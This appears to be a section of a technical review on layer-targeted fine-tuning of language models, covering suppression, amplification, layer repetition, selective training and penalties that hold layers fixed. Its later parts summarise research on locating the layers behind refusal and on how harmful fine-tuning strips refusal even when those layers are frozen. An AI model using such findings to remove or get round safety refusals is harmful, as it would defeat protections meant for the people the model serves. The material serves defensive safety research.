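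A classifier may be able to recover an answer from a model's internal vectors even when the model never uses it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found this in a simple task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. They trained linear classifiers on the vectors inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At the last token of the word, the classifiers found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words they weren't trained on. The models' own answers were little more accurate than the 33% expected from guessing.

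Datta and colleagues traced much of the loss to the end of the network. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, the last layer's attention lowered the probability of the right count by about 9 points on average, and its MLP lowered it by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the suppression, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Some information also disappeared earlier, as it passed from the word to the end of the prompt, where the classifiers did worse.

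This is a problem for ULA because its gradient can't reach the suppressing layers. PragWorld lists Phi's last layer as harmful, and the highest classifier is at layer 9. Only the task loss can train the later layers to use what ULA makes readable. To check whether they do, researchers can find the direction in which a classifier separates "yes" from "no" and remove that direction from the layer's output. If the model's answers stay the same, it isn't using the information in that direction.

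The classifier may also compute the answer itself. Suppose one entry of the MLP output is +1 when the question names the object that was moved and −1 when it names another, and a second entry is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The answer is "yes" when the two entries have the same sign. A two-layer classifier can learn this rule, though a linear one cannot, and its loss would fall to nearly zero without any change in the model.

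The check is to freeze the model after training, discard the ULA classifiers and train new linear ones on conversations that ULA didn't use. The new classifiers should do better than ones trained the same way on a model with plain fine-tuning. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for models trained to predict text from any depth. Training only the output head of a shortened model still left it about six times worse than a model trained at that depth, so at least in that case, the gain required a change in the layers themselves.

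ULA could also teach earlier layers a shortcut. Qwen's layer 0 is the extreme case, because its MLP receives only the last token and whatever a single attention step has copied from the other words. That is enough to detect "didn't" somewhere in the conversation, but probably not to determine that "he" is Noah and that the denial is about oranges. The easiest way to lower the loss there is to use individual words as clues. The training data do little to prevent this, because the synthetic split has no alterations that add or remove a negation.

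The closest evidence on which layers contain shortcuts comes from image models. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) included datasets where the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, such as hair colour with gender. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data worked best, which suggests that the earlier layers already had the necessary features and only the last layer relied on the wrong ones. A loss that trains early layers to predict the label could undo this advantage. Researchers can check for this by measuring the classifiers' robust accuracy, which should be low for any that rely on single words.

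Free-form tasks such as summarisation and conversation have no single label for a classifier to predict, so training can instead use the next token as the target at every position. *Telescopic Language Models* runs each batch twice, once through the full model and once through its first k layers, with k chosen at random each time, and trains both passes to predict the same next tokens. *MoSE* (2025) applies losses at several depths in an encoder, which produces representations of text rather than generating it. The objective of Tan and colleagues also works on free text, and because it reuses the model's own unembedding matrix, a separate classifier can't account for any improvement. Their collapse at 50 steps shows why such a run should also track the full model's perplexity on ordinary text.

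### Scaling a layer up

The most direct way to amplify a layer is to set the gate ξ from the ablation test above 1. With ξ = 1.2, the output (−0.1, 0.4) becomes (−0.12, 0.48). Because the matrix W_down is the last step in the MLP, multiplying it by 1.2 has the same effect and adds no computation when the model runs. Like the HLS penalty, this scaling applies to both the useful and misleading parts of the output.

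The ablation test doesn't show whether scaling a layer above ξ = 1 would help. It compares ξ = 0 with ξ = 1, and the questions that the layer helps the model get right are already right at ξ = 1. For example, if the right answer is behind by 0.2 without the layer and the layer adds 0.3, the right answer leads by 0.1 at ξ = 1 and 0.25 at ξ = 1.5, so scaling up gains nothing. If the right answer to another question leads by 0.5 without the layer and the layer subtracts 0.4, the lead falls from 0.1 at ξ = 1 to −0.1 at ξ = 1.5, and the model's answer becomes wrong. A layer that is useful at its normal strength can therefore be harmful at a higher one. Trying a few values between 1 and 1.5 on separate questions takes no training, but there seems to be no published test of this on layers chosen for being useful.

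*Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to literal amplification with a loss for recognising emotions. For each layer, it adds a vector e, the direction associated with the right label, to the layer's state h. It then penalises the squared difference between h + e and h. As written, this difference is always e, so changing h can't reduce the loss. The loss can train h only if the program treats h + e as a fixed target. The gradient then pushes h in the direction of e with the same strength at every step. Unlike ULA's push, this one doesn't fade once the label is easy to read.

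### Running layers twice

Repeating a layer is different from doubling its output, because the second pass starts from the result of the first. If a layer moves a value 80% of the way towards 1, starting from 0, one pass gives 0.8 and a second gives 0.96, while doubling the first change would overshoot to 1.6.

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a model that topped the public Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. The model was a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B modified to run a block of seven middle layers twice, with no further training. According to *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng chose the block using hard maths questions and a test of emotional understanding rather than the leaderboard's own questions.

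The gain varied across benchmarks. *RYS XLarge*, the model's description page, reports that the average score rose by 2.61%. Scores rose by 17.72% on MuSR (multi-step reasoning over stories), 8.16% on hard maths and 0.31% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions), but fell by 2.05% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. These are probably relative changes, because the page's six benchmark figures average 4.87%, not 2.61%.

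The results also suggest that labels for single layers are the wrong basis for choosing which layers to repeat. Ng (posting as dnhkng, 2026) reported in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* that repeating one layer did nothing, repeating about seven worked, and repeating too many made the model worse. Phi's useful layers, 2, 9 and 16, are far apart, so they don't identify a block to repeat. *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist's blog post, reports a 12% gain from repeating one layer in a small model, but this was the best result from a search through 667 configurations, so it is likely to be partly due to chance.

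Pre-training does not train a layer to take its own output as input, but fine-tuning can. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) combines repetition with an intermediate loss. In its example, Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and the model must say who comes three steps after Ben. The loss trains the state to encode Max after the first pass through the repeated block, Eve after the second and Kai after the third. Training then continues with a loss on the final answer alone, to test whether the step-by-step method persists without the intermediate labels. ULA could use the same test by setting α to zero for the last part of training and checking whether the answer stays readable.

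### Training only the important layers

The remaining option is to decide which layers may change. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, developed a method called ILA to find the layers that matter most when a model learns to follow instructions. Their "layers" are single weight matrices, of which Llama 2-7B has 225. The method has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA until the loss is stable. Each matrix i now has a change Δ_i.
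2. Hold these changes fixed and multiply each by a number γ_i between 0 and 1. Train only these numbers to minimise the loss, and rank the matrices by the result.

A matrix is important here if the model depends on the change fine-tuning makes to it, whereas a layer in PragWorld is useful if the model depends on the layer's original output. A layer could easily be useful in PragWorld's sense without containing important matrices, or the reverse.

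Shi and colleagues compared the top 75% of matrices across three instruction datasets. The overlap (the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.89 to 0.93, but two random sets of this size would already overlap by about 0.60. The agreement is clearer in the bottom 25%, where an overlap of 0.90 at the top implies about 0.73, compared with 0.14 by chance. Changing the dataset made no more difference than changing the random seed, which gave 0.91 to 0.92. The overlap between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B was only 0.70. One ranking may therefore serve many similar datasets but not a new model. All three datasets teach general instruction-following, so a narrow yes/no task might need its own ranking.

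Freezing the least important 25% gave small gains. With LoRA on Llama 2-7B, the MMLU score rose from 44.58 to 45.78, and the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations, rose from 4.02 to 4.33. A second comparison with the same model and dataset gave MT-Bench scores of 3.98 and 4.15, so part of the difference is noise. Freezing randomly chosen matrices instead gave MT-Bench scores of 3.96 and 3.89 and MMLU scores of 44.23 and 43.98. On Mistral-7B, training only the top 30% gave an MT-Bench score of 4.75, against 4.68 for training everything and 4.39 for training only the top 10%.

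The best part of a network to train depends on how the new data differs from the old. Lee, Chen and colleagues tested training only some layers of image models, which they called surgical fine-tuning. When the new images were blurred or noisy, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost three points. On satellite images from new regions, training the last three layers scored 44.9%, against 38.9% for the whole model and 36.0% for the embedding layer alone. On medical images from new hospitals, training the embedding layer did best, scoring 95.6% against 92.3% for the whole model. The advantage on corrupted images shrank with more training data. Choosing layers automatically by the size of their gradients beat full fine-tuning but not the best choice by hand.

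*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) recommends training the middle layers of a language model, from about 20% to 80% of its depth. Training only these layers in OLMo2-7B beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on GSM8K. In Phi-3.5-mini, this range is roughly layers 6 to 25, whereas ULA applies its extra gradient to layers 0 to 9.

Selective training is the easiest of these alternatives to add to PragWorld. Researchers could restrict LoRA to Phi's layers 2, 9 and 16, to the top layers in an ILA ranking, or to three random layers, and compare the results with ULA's (see "Comparing suppression with amplification"). None of these runs needs a classifier or a value for α. The ranking also takes little compute. A quarter to half of a normal training run was enough for its first stage, and the second took 11 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model.

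## Holding layers in place instead

Suppression and amplification both change what a layer does. A third option is to keep the layer close to its state before fine-tuning, by freezing its weights or penalising changes to its weights or outputs. This is useful when a layer already does something worth keeping, such as recalling facts or helping the model decline dangerous requests, and the new training data would not preserve that behaviour.

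HLS penalises the size of an output, whereas a holding penalty covers only the change in it:

HLS penalty = ‖h‖²

holding penalty = ‖h − h_0‖²

Here h_0 is the unmodified model's output on the same input. Suppose a layer's output was (−0.1, 0.4) before fine-tuning and is now (0.1, 0.3). The HLS penalty is 0.10 and pulls the output towards (0, 0), where the layer adds nothing. The holding penalty is 0.05 and pulls the output back towards (−0.1, 0.4).

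A holding penalty is zero when training starts, so it can only resist changes that the task loss makes. It can't correct errors that a layer already causes, such as wrong answers on PragWorld.

### Protecting knowledge in the lower layers

Fine-tuning on one task often lowers a model's scores on others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) try to limit it by penalising LoRA's changes to the weights, most strongly in the lower layers.

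Their reasoning rests partly on causal tracing (see "When the layer labels mislead"). In Llama-2-7B, restoring the lower layers after adding noise to the input had the largest effect. In versions fine-tuned for maths or code, the largest effect shifted to higher layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower layers hold general knowledge and that fine-tuning builds task knowledge in higher ones. This is weak support for the method, since Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where an edit will work. The traces also used material such as maths problems, which is a poor test of general knowledge.

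A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. They trained only a few layers at a time on mathematical reasoning and measured performance on general knowledge (MMLU) and simple arithmetic word problems (AddSub). The scores are in per cent.

| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest two | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest six | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest two | 43.85 | 13.42 |
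| Highest six | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training the lowest two layers lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points and did not improve arithmetic, while training the highest two raised the arithmetic score by ten points with almost no loss on MMLU. This supports holding the lower layers in place, whether or not Zhang and colleagues interpret the tracing results correctly.

The L2-LoRA loss is

total loss = task loss + η Σ_l s_l ‖B_l A_l‖²

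where B_l A_l is the change that LoRA makes to the weights of layer l, η is the overall strength of the penalty and s_l is the relative strength for that layer. The tracing scores could supply s_l, but to save computation Zhang and colleagues replace them with a fixed schedule. The strength is 1 in the lowest third of the layers and a smaller number τ in the highest third. In between it follows

s_l = τ + (1 − τ)(1 − p)³

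with p rising from 0 to 1 across the middle third. If τ is 0.1, the strength halfway through the network is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125, or about 0.21. The schedule therefore spares anyone the layer-by-layer testing that PragWorld's labels require. It also can't adapt to a model that keeps something important higher up.

In the main test, Llama-7B, a 2023 model, was fine-tuned on common-sense reasoning. Its MMLU score fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with plain LoRA, but only to 28.3% with L2-LoRA. L2-LoRA also scored higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions among the common-sense tasks, with 65.6% against 61.3% for plain LoRA.

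The MMLU result is weak evidence of protection. Guessing scores 25%, so this model's score could fall less than five points before reaching chance. In a second comparison in the paper, plain LoRA scored 25.7% after the same training, which halves L2-LoRA's advantage. After two more rounds of fine-tuning, on maths and then on general instructions, plain LoRA scored 23.3% and L2-LoRA 23.6%, both below chance. Either the protection wore off or the test could no longer detect it. Testing a model that starts well above chance would show which.

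L2-LoRA's results on the new tasks are mixed. Llama-2-7B reached 65.3% on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 60.6% for plain LoRA and 66.5% for full fine-tuning. Over eight common-sense tests it averaged 79.9%, compared with 77.6% for plain LoRA and 79.7% for DoRA, another variant of LoRA. No baseline applies the same penalty to every layer, so it is unclear whether favouring the lower layers matters or whether any penalty on the changes would work as well.

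The penalty moved the changes into the upper layers. Judging by the scales of the paper's two graphs, some attention weights there changed several times as much as under plain LoRA. This shift is harmless if the upper layers contain nothing worth protecting, but it is a serious problem for refusal.

The idea of treating lower layers more strictly is older than LoRA. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, set a hard limit on how far each layer's weights could move:

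‖W_l − W_l,0‖ ≤ D × γ^(l−1)

With D = 1 and γ = 1.2, the limit is 1 for the first layer and about 5.2 for the tenth. Li and Zhang worked mainly with image classifiers, in which lower layers detect general features and upper layers detect class-specific ones. They found that plain fine-tuning already moved the upper layers furthest, so an equal limit for all layers had no effect on the lower ones. They wanted to stop a large model from memorising a small dataset, not to preserve its earlier abilities. Combined with a method for correcting wrong labels, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 1.76 points on seven image tasks.

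### Locating the layers behind refusal

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that refusal depends on most, so that fine-tuning could leave them alone. Their search has four steps:

1. Put 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions into the same template and record the vector at the last token after each layer. The last token belongs to the template, so its vector is identical for every question until the layers start to change it.
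2. Measure the angle between the vectors of two ordinary questions, and between those of an ordinary and a malicious one. Average the difference over 500 random choices. The layers where the second angle grows larger than the first give a rough range.
3. Multiply the weights in that range by a number such as 1.2 and count how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refuses.
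4. Move each end of the range by a layer at a time and keep the range with the largest effect on that count.

The third step counts over-refusals because the models already refused nearly every malicious question, which left little room for change. In Llama-3-8B, scaling up layers 7 to 12 cut the number of malicious questions the model did not refuse from 29 to 9. Adding layer 6 left the number at 9, so this count couldn't show whether layer 6 belonged in the range.

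Phi-3-mini shows how the fourth step works. The unmodified model refused 270 of the 721 harmless questions. The other counts are for weights multiplied by 1.2.

| Layers scaled up | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| 12–15 | 293 |
| 11–14 | 329 |
| 11–15 | 368 |
| 11–16 | 311 |
| 10–15 | 350 |

Adding or removing a layer at either end of 11–15 lowers the count. Multiplying the weights by 0.8 instead identified the same range, with refusals falling to 149. The effect therefore works in both directions, which PragWorld's ablation test can't show. The factor has to stay close to 1. At 1.5, Llama-3-8B produced repetitive nonsense when asked how to kill time.

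The final ranges, counting layers from 0, were 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B, 6–11 in the 18-layer Gemma-2B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. The Phi-3-mini range matters for PragWorld because HLS penalises two of these layers, 11 and 13, in the closely related Phi-3.5-mini. Refusal may depend on the same layers in that model, and HLS shrinks their output using training data that contain no dangerous requests. This is a good reason to measure refusal after HLS (see "Checking for damage to other abilities").

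### Freezing the safety layers

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the four models with these layers frozen, a method they call Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). The table gives the percentage of 520 malicious requests that each model answered before and after training on 1,000 ordinary examples. The last two columns are controls, in which Li and colleagues froze all the layers below or above the safety layers instead.

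| | Before | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen | Lower layers frozen | Higher layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in all four models. Control experiments showed that the benefit depended on which layers were frozen. In Llama-3-8B, freezing 19 higher layers prevented far less damage than freezing the seven safety layers, and freezing the six lowest layers made the damage worse.

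Freezing did little harm to performance on the measures that Li and colleagues used. The models' answers overlapped with reference answers about as much as after full fine-tuning, and scores on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, stayed within half a point. However, most of the training data was general conversation, which these chat models could already handle. Tasks that require new skills are a harder test, and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. Llama-3-8B trained on GSM8K reached 75.9% with all layers free and 54.7% with the safety layers frozen.

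The protection also weakened when Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the data. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2-7B answered 7.9% of the malicious requests when they froze its safety layers, compared with 26.0% when they trained every layer. With 200 harmful examples, freezing still lowered the rate, but only from 93.5% to 68.3%.

### A limit of freezing

Lee, Lee and colleagues examined this weakness in six models from four families in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026). They located refusal differently, by copying the original model's internal state at one layer into a version that harmful fine-tuning had damaged. This restored refusal when the layer was beyond a certain depth. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, that meant freezing 18 of the 32 layers, far more than SPPFT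 freezes.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B explicitly refused. In the middle two rows, the harmful examples were part of a larger, otherwise ordinary dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusal with layers frozen |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.92–0.96 |
| 5% harmful | 0.74–0.92 |
| 15% harmful | 0.08–0.14 |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.00–0.01 |

With a hundred harmful examples, refusal was near zero on all six models, and the damage appeared in other layers. Lee and colleagues also froze the layer ranges that Li and colleagues had published, in the same four models. Refusal ended between 0.00 and 0.19, no better than when they froze an equal number of layers elsewhere.

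These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues mostly used harmless data or mixed the harmful examples with a thousand ordinary ones. Freezing protects someone whose dataset contains a few harmful examples by accident, and still lets the model learn its task, but it doesn't protect against anyone who can choose how much of the data is harmful.

Counting only explicit refusals also slightly understates how much safe behaviour remained. On all six models, Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, rated fewer responses unsafe when the layers were frozen. Many of the responses it rated safe that were not outright refusals included a legal or ethical warning. The models therefore kept some of their caution, though not enough to rely on.

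Lee and colleagues also found that information about harm remains in a model after it stops refusing. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal vectors to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it to the damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 89% to 99.7% of the time. Similar classifiers did almost as well on models that had never had safety training. Li and colleagues had found no difference in angle in such models and concluded that the models can't tell harmful questions from harmless ones, but an average angle evidently misses information that a classifier can find. Safety training seems mainly to add a link between this information and the decision to refuse, and harmful fine-tuning seems mainly to remove that link.

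### Penalising movement along a safety direction

If the decision to refuse corresponds to a direction in the model's internal vectors, a penalty can hold that direction in place and leave everything else free to change. In August 2026, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues proposed such a penalty in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* for models that become less safe after training on harmless reasoning examples.

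The effect appears in some models but not others. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples of maths, code and general reasoning with long worked solutions. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. Qwen2.5-14B didn't become less safe, and neither of two models from other developers fulfilled more harmful requests.

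To find the safety direction, they took 520 harmful requests and paired each with a refusal and with a compliant answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for the compliant answers from the average for the refusals and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction S_l for layer l, which stays fixed during training. The displacement of the layer is

d_l = (h_l − h_l,0) · S_l

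Here h_l is the vector after layer l in the model under training, and h_l,0 is the vector that the original model produces on the same input. The loss is

total loss = cross-entropy + γ × (1/|M|) Σ_l d_l²

where M is the set of penalised layers. Suppose S_l is (1, 0) and training moves a vector from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.9). The displacement is −0.6 and its square is 0.36. The change in the second entry costs nothing, so the model can use it to learn the task.

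Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which makes this penalty far stronger than the losses in PragWorld. A displacement of 1 in every penalised layer adds 0.5 to the total loss. Plain fine-tuning had moved the 7B model by about 7 on harmful prompts in the layers they chose, so the penalty can easily outweigh a task loss of around 1.

The penalty uses only the reasoning examples. Each example runs through the model twice, once with the LoRA additions and once without, and the difference between the runs is the displacement. Zhu and colleagues argue that the protection carries over to harmful requests because the LoRA weights are the same for every input. But the same change in weights can have a small effect on a maths problem and a large one on a dangerous request, so shared weights don't guarantee this, and only the results can support the claim.

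They chose the layers where plain fine-tuning had changed the model's vectors more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which were layers 20–26 in the 3B model and 15–19 in the 7B model. The table shows the results for these and other choices of layers, as percentages. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Layers penalised | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench | GPQA |
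|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Not fine-tuned | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 |
| 3B | None | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3 | 46.0 | 25.0 |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7 | 62.8 | 26.8 |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 |
| 7B | Not fine-tuned | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 |
| 7B | None | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3 | 79.1 | 29.9 |

In the 7B model, holding the first choice of layers, 15–19, in place fully restored safety. It also brought the average displacement in layers 20–24 from −15.9 to −0.09, so the drift in those later layers may have been only a result of drift in the earlier ones.

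The 3B model behaved differently. Penalising layers 20–26 brought their displacement close to zero, but later layers drifted as much as before and the model remained unsafe. When the penalty covered only layers 20 and 21, the drift in the next five layers grew to 2.8 times its previous size. Zhu and colleagues call this displacement compensation. It resembles what Lee and colleagues saw with frozen layers, although here the data were harmless and nobody was trying to undo the protection.

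Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 solved the problem in the 3B model, but adding layers 20–23 in the 7B model made it less safe again. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend including only layers that change more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The rule fits both models, but two models are weak evidence for it. They also used the same 300 harmful requests to decide whether to extend the range and to measure the final results. Scores on SafetyBench, a more independent check, recovered in both models.

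The penalty probably makes models worse at some tasks. All five penalised runs scored lower on GPQA than plain fine-tuning did. For the 7B model, the best penalised run got 20 fewer questions right out of 448 than plain fine-tuning, though this compares only one run of each. But on a set of 30 competition maths problems, the penalised 7B model did better, scoring 15.0% against 10.8% for plain fine-tuning.

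The 7B model also became safer partly by losing some of what it had learned. After plain fine-tuning, it reasoned at length in 60% of its responses to harmful requests, and 39% of those were harmful. With the penalty, it reasoned at length in only 18%, and 42% of those were harmful, so long reasoning became rarer but no safer. The 3B model came closer to what a holding penalty is supposed to do, because every response under the penalty contained long reasoning and the harmful share of such responses fell from 42% to 10%.

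### Constraining weights and activations together

Freezing acts on weights and the safety-direction penalty acts on activations, the vectors that the model computes. In April 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that a defence needs to constrain both. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, small changes in each alter the result by approximately

W_0 Δh + ΔW h_0

where W_0 and h_0 are the original values. Freezing the layer makes ΔW zero, but the first term remains. For example, if W is 2 and the input is 1, the output is 2. Training the layers below can raise the input to 1.5, and the output of the frozen layer becomes 3. A penalty on activations leaves a different gap, because it covers only the prompts used to compute it. On other prompts, the new weights may produce very different outputs.

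This argument shows that neither constraint is enough alone when a constraint covers only part of the network, as it does in SPPFT. Peng and colleagues present the proof without that limit, but if every weight in the network stays fixed, no activation can change on any given input.

Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), has two parts. The part for weights acts on W_down, the last matrix in the MLP, in the middle layers. Before training, Peng and colleagues record the inputs to this matrix on harmful prompts that the model refuses, and find the directions in which those inputs hardly vary. During training, they keep only the part of each update that acts along these directions:

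ΔW ← ΔW Π

Suppose the inputs on harmful prompts always have the form (a, 0), and one row of an update is (0.3, 0.2). The projection Π reduces this row to (0, 0.2). The update then leaves the output for the harmful input (1, 0) unchanged, but it still changes the output for a new-task input of (1, 1) by 0.2.

This guarantee holds only while harmful prompts keep producing the same inputs to the matrix, and training in other parts of the model can change those. The second part of CWAC is meant to prevent that. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each vector down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues pick the 100 features most closely tied to refusal and hold them in place:

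total loss = task loss + λ × (1/B) Σ_b ‖z_b − z_b,0‖²

Here z_b contains the feature values on harmful prompt b, z_b,0 contains their original values, B is the number of harmful prompts in the batch and λ is 0.5. Unlike the safety-direction penalty, this penalty requires harmful prompts throughout training, though the model never learns to answer them.

Peng and colleagues tested each part separately. The table gives the percentage of responses to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over fine-tuning on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, and solving GSM8K problems. Two of the averages differ from those printed in the paper, which don't match its own scores for the three tasks.

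| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.2 | 52.2 | 64.8 | 48.7 |
| SPPFT | 24.3 | 23.1 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| CWAC, weights only | 14.5 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| CWAC, activations only | 19.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 20.0 |
| CWAC, both | 12.8 | 10.9 | 23.8 | 10.1 |

The combination did best on three of the four models. On Mistral-7B, the weight constraint alone did better, which counts against the claim that a defence needs both. The advantage on Llama-2-7B is under two points, too small to trust given how much results vary between the paper's experiments. Plain fine-tuning, for example, left Llama-3-8B with a score of 66.0 in the main comparison but 52.2 in this one. The gains on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B are larger and more convincing. Every version of CWAC did better than SPPFT on every model.

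With both constraints, all four models were slightly more accurate on the new tasks than with plain fine-tuning, and 4 to 5 points more accurate than with the weight constraint alone. This is surprising because extra constraints usually reduce accuracy. They may have prevented overfitting here, but Peng and colleagues don't test that explanation.

CWAC also led to fewer unsafe responses than SPPFT when the data contained harmful examples. With 5% harmful data in the sentiment task, the share of unsafe responses from Llama-2-7B was 72.7% after plain fine-tuning, 40.9% with SPPFT and 10.5% with CWAC. At 50% harmful data, the shares were 82.0%, 64.9% and 30.8%. Peng and colleagues didn't test CWAC against an attacker who knows which features and directions it protects, so it may be less robust than these figures suggest.

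After the preparation, the method adds little computation. Training the autoencoder took about 6.5 hours on one graphics card and finding the directions took 18 minutes, but the results can be reused for many fine-tuning runs. Each pass through the training data took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42.

### Holding layers during PragWorld training

A holding penalty could work alongside HLS or ULA if it is applied to different text. It would protect a layer's other behaviour if applied to ordinary text and dangerous requests, but on PragWorld questions it would hinder the improvement that training is supposed to bring. For Phi-3.5-mini, an obvious trial is to add a few ordinary and dangerous prompts to each batch and penalise changes in layers 11 to 15 on those prompts only, while HLS suppresses layers 11 and 13 on the PragWorld questions.

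The two penalties would partly conflict, because the same weights process both kinds of text. If HLS can only shrink a layer's output on PragWorld by shrinking it on everything, the holding penalty will rise as the HLS penalty falls. Plotting one against the other during training would show how far the layer's two uses can be separated. Researchers should also track the change in every other layer, since the drift in Qwen2.5-3B continued beyond the penalised layers.

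## Comparing suppression with amplification

No published result shows whether HLS or ULA works better, or whether either improves on plain fine-tuning. Vashistha and colleagues tried both on two models but reported only how accuracy changed when they switched off layers in the trained models. The nearest comparison comes from work on refusal, where one method retrains the layer that most strengthens refusal and the layer that most weakens it. A fair trial of HLS and ULA is feasible but needs more test questions than PragWorld's manual split contains.

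### The four PragWorld runs

Vashistha and colleagues report four runs, using each method once on Phi-3.5-mini and once on Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated the ablation test on all four trained models and found that switching off any layer lowered accuracy. Before training, switching off some of the same layers had raised accuracy, so they conclude that both methods reduced the effect of the harmful layers.

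The results appear only as graphs, without numerical accuracies in the text or tables. In the conference proceedings, Vashistha and colleagues show HLS only on Phi and ULA only on Qwen, so readers cannot compare the two methods on the same model. The extended version adds the other two combinations. Neither version reports robust accuracy, the benchmark's main measure, for HLS or ULA. Neither compares the methods with standard fine-tuning or reports runs with different random seeds.

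Vashistha and colleagues state on their project page that the two strategies "significantly improve robustness", but the tables there cover only the unmodified and plainly fine-tuned models. *Factuality Evaluation Using Reasoning and World Modeling* (Vashistha, 2026), a two-page research summary, adds that the methods improved entity tracking but gives no figures. The paper reports entity-tracking scores only for the unmodified and plainly fine-tuned models. Plain fine-tuning raised Phi's score from 297 to 301 correct answers out of 364, and Qwen's from 287 to 302. The layer terms in HLS and ULA can be credited with an improvement only if those methods beat the plainly fine-tuned scores.

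The accuracies may also cover training questions. The graphs show accuracy on "the entire dataset", and the team's other fine-tuning runs used the 2,114 synthetic examples. If the HLS and ULA runs used those examples too, and "the entire dataset" means both splits, then 81% of the questions used to measure accuracy were also used in training.

This could produce a large gain by itself. The unmodified Phi correctly answers 1,706 of the synthetic questions and 375 of the 500 manual ones, or 79.6% overall. If training raised its synthetic score to 98% and left its manual score unchanged, overall accuracy would rise to 93.6%, a gain of 14 points without any improvement on new conversations.

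### What a drop after ablation means

If HLS had shrunk an MLP's output almost to nothing, zeroing that MLP should have little effect. Suppose an MLP lowers the right answer's lead by 0.3 on some questions, and training shrinks this effect to 0.01. Zeroing the MLP then changes an answer only if the lead was already within about 0.01 of zero, which is true of very few questions. A clear drop in accuracy after zeroing means that the MLP still contributes to correct answers.

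HLS could still have worked, because the task loss can preserve the useful part of a penalised layer while the penalty shrinks the rest. Switching off such a layer would lower accuracy. But accuracy would also drop if the penalty had done nothing and ordinary training had made the layer more useful. Comparing the length of each penalised MLP's output after HLS and after plain fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations. If the lengths are about equal, the penalty probably had little effect.

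The four runs offer some evidence that ordinary training was responsible, because layers that neither method targeted also stopped being harmful. HLS on Phi put no penalty on layers 5 and 6, which the team had labelled harmful, yet after training, switching them off lowered accuracy. The ULA runs provide stronger evidence. Phi's harmful layers 11, 13, 17 and 31 and Qwen's 15, 19 and 20 received no gradient from the classifiers, so they were trained only on the task loss, yet all seven stopped being harmful.

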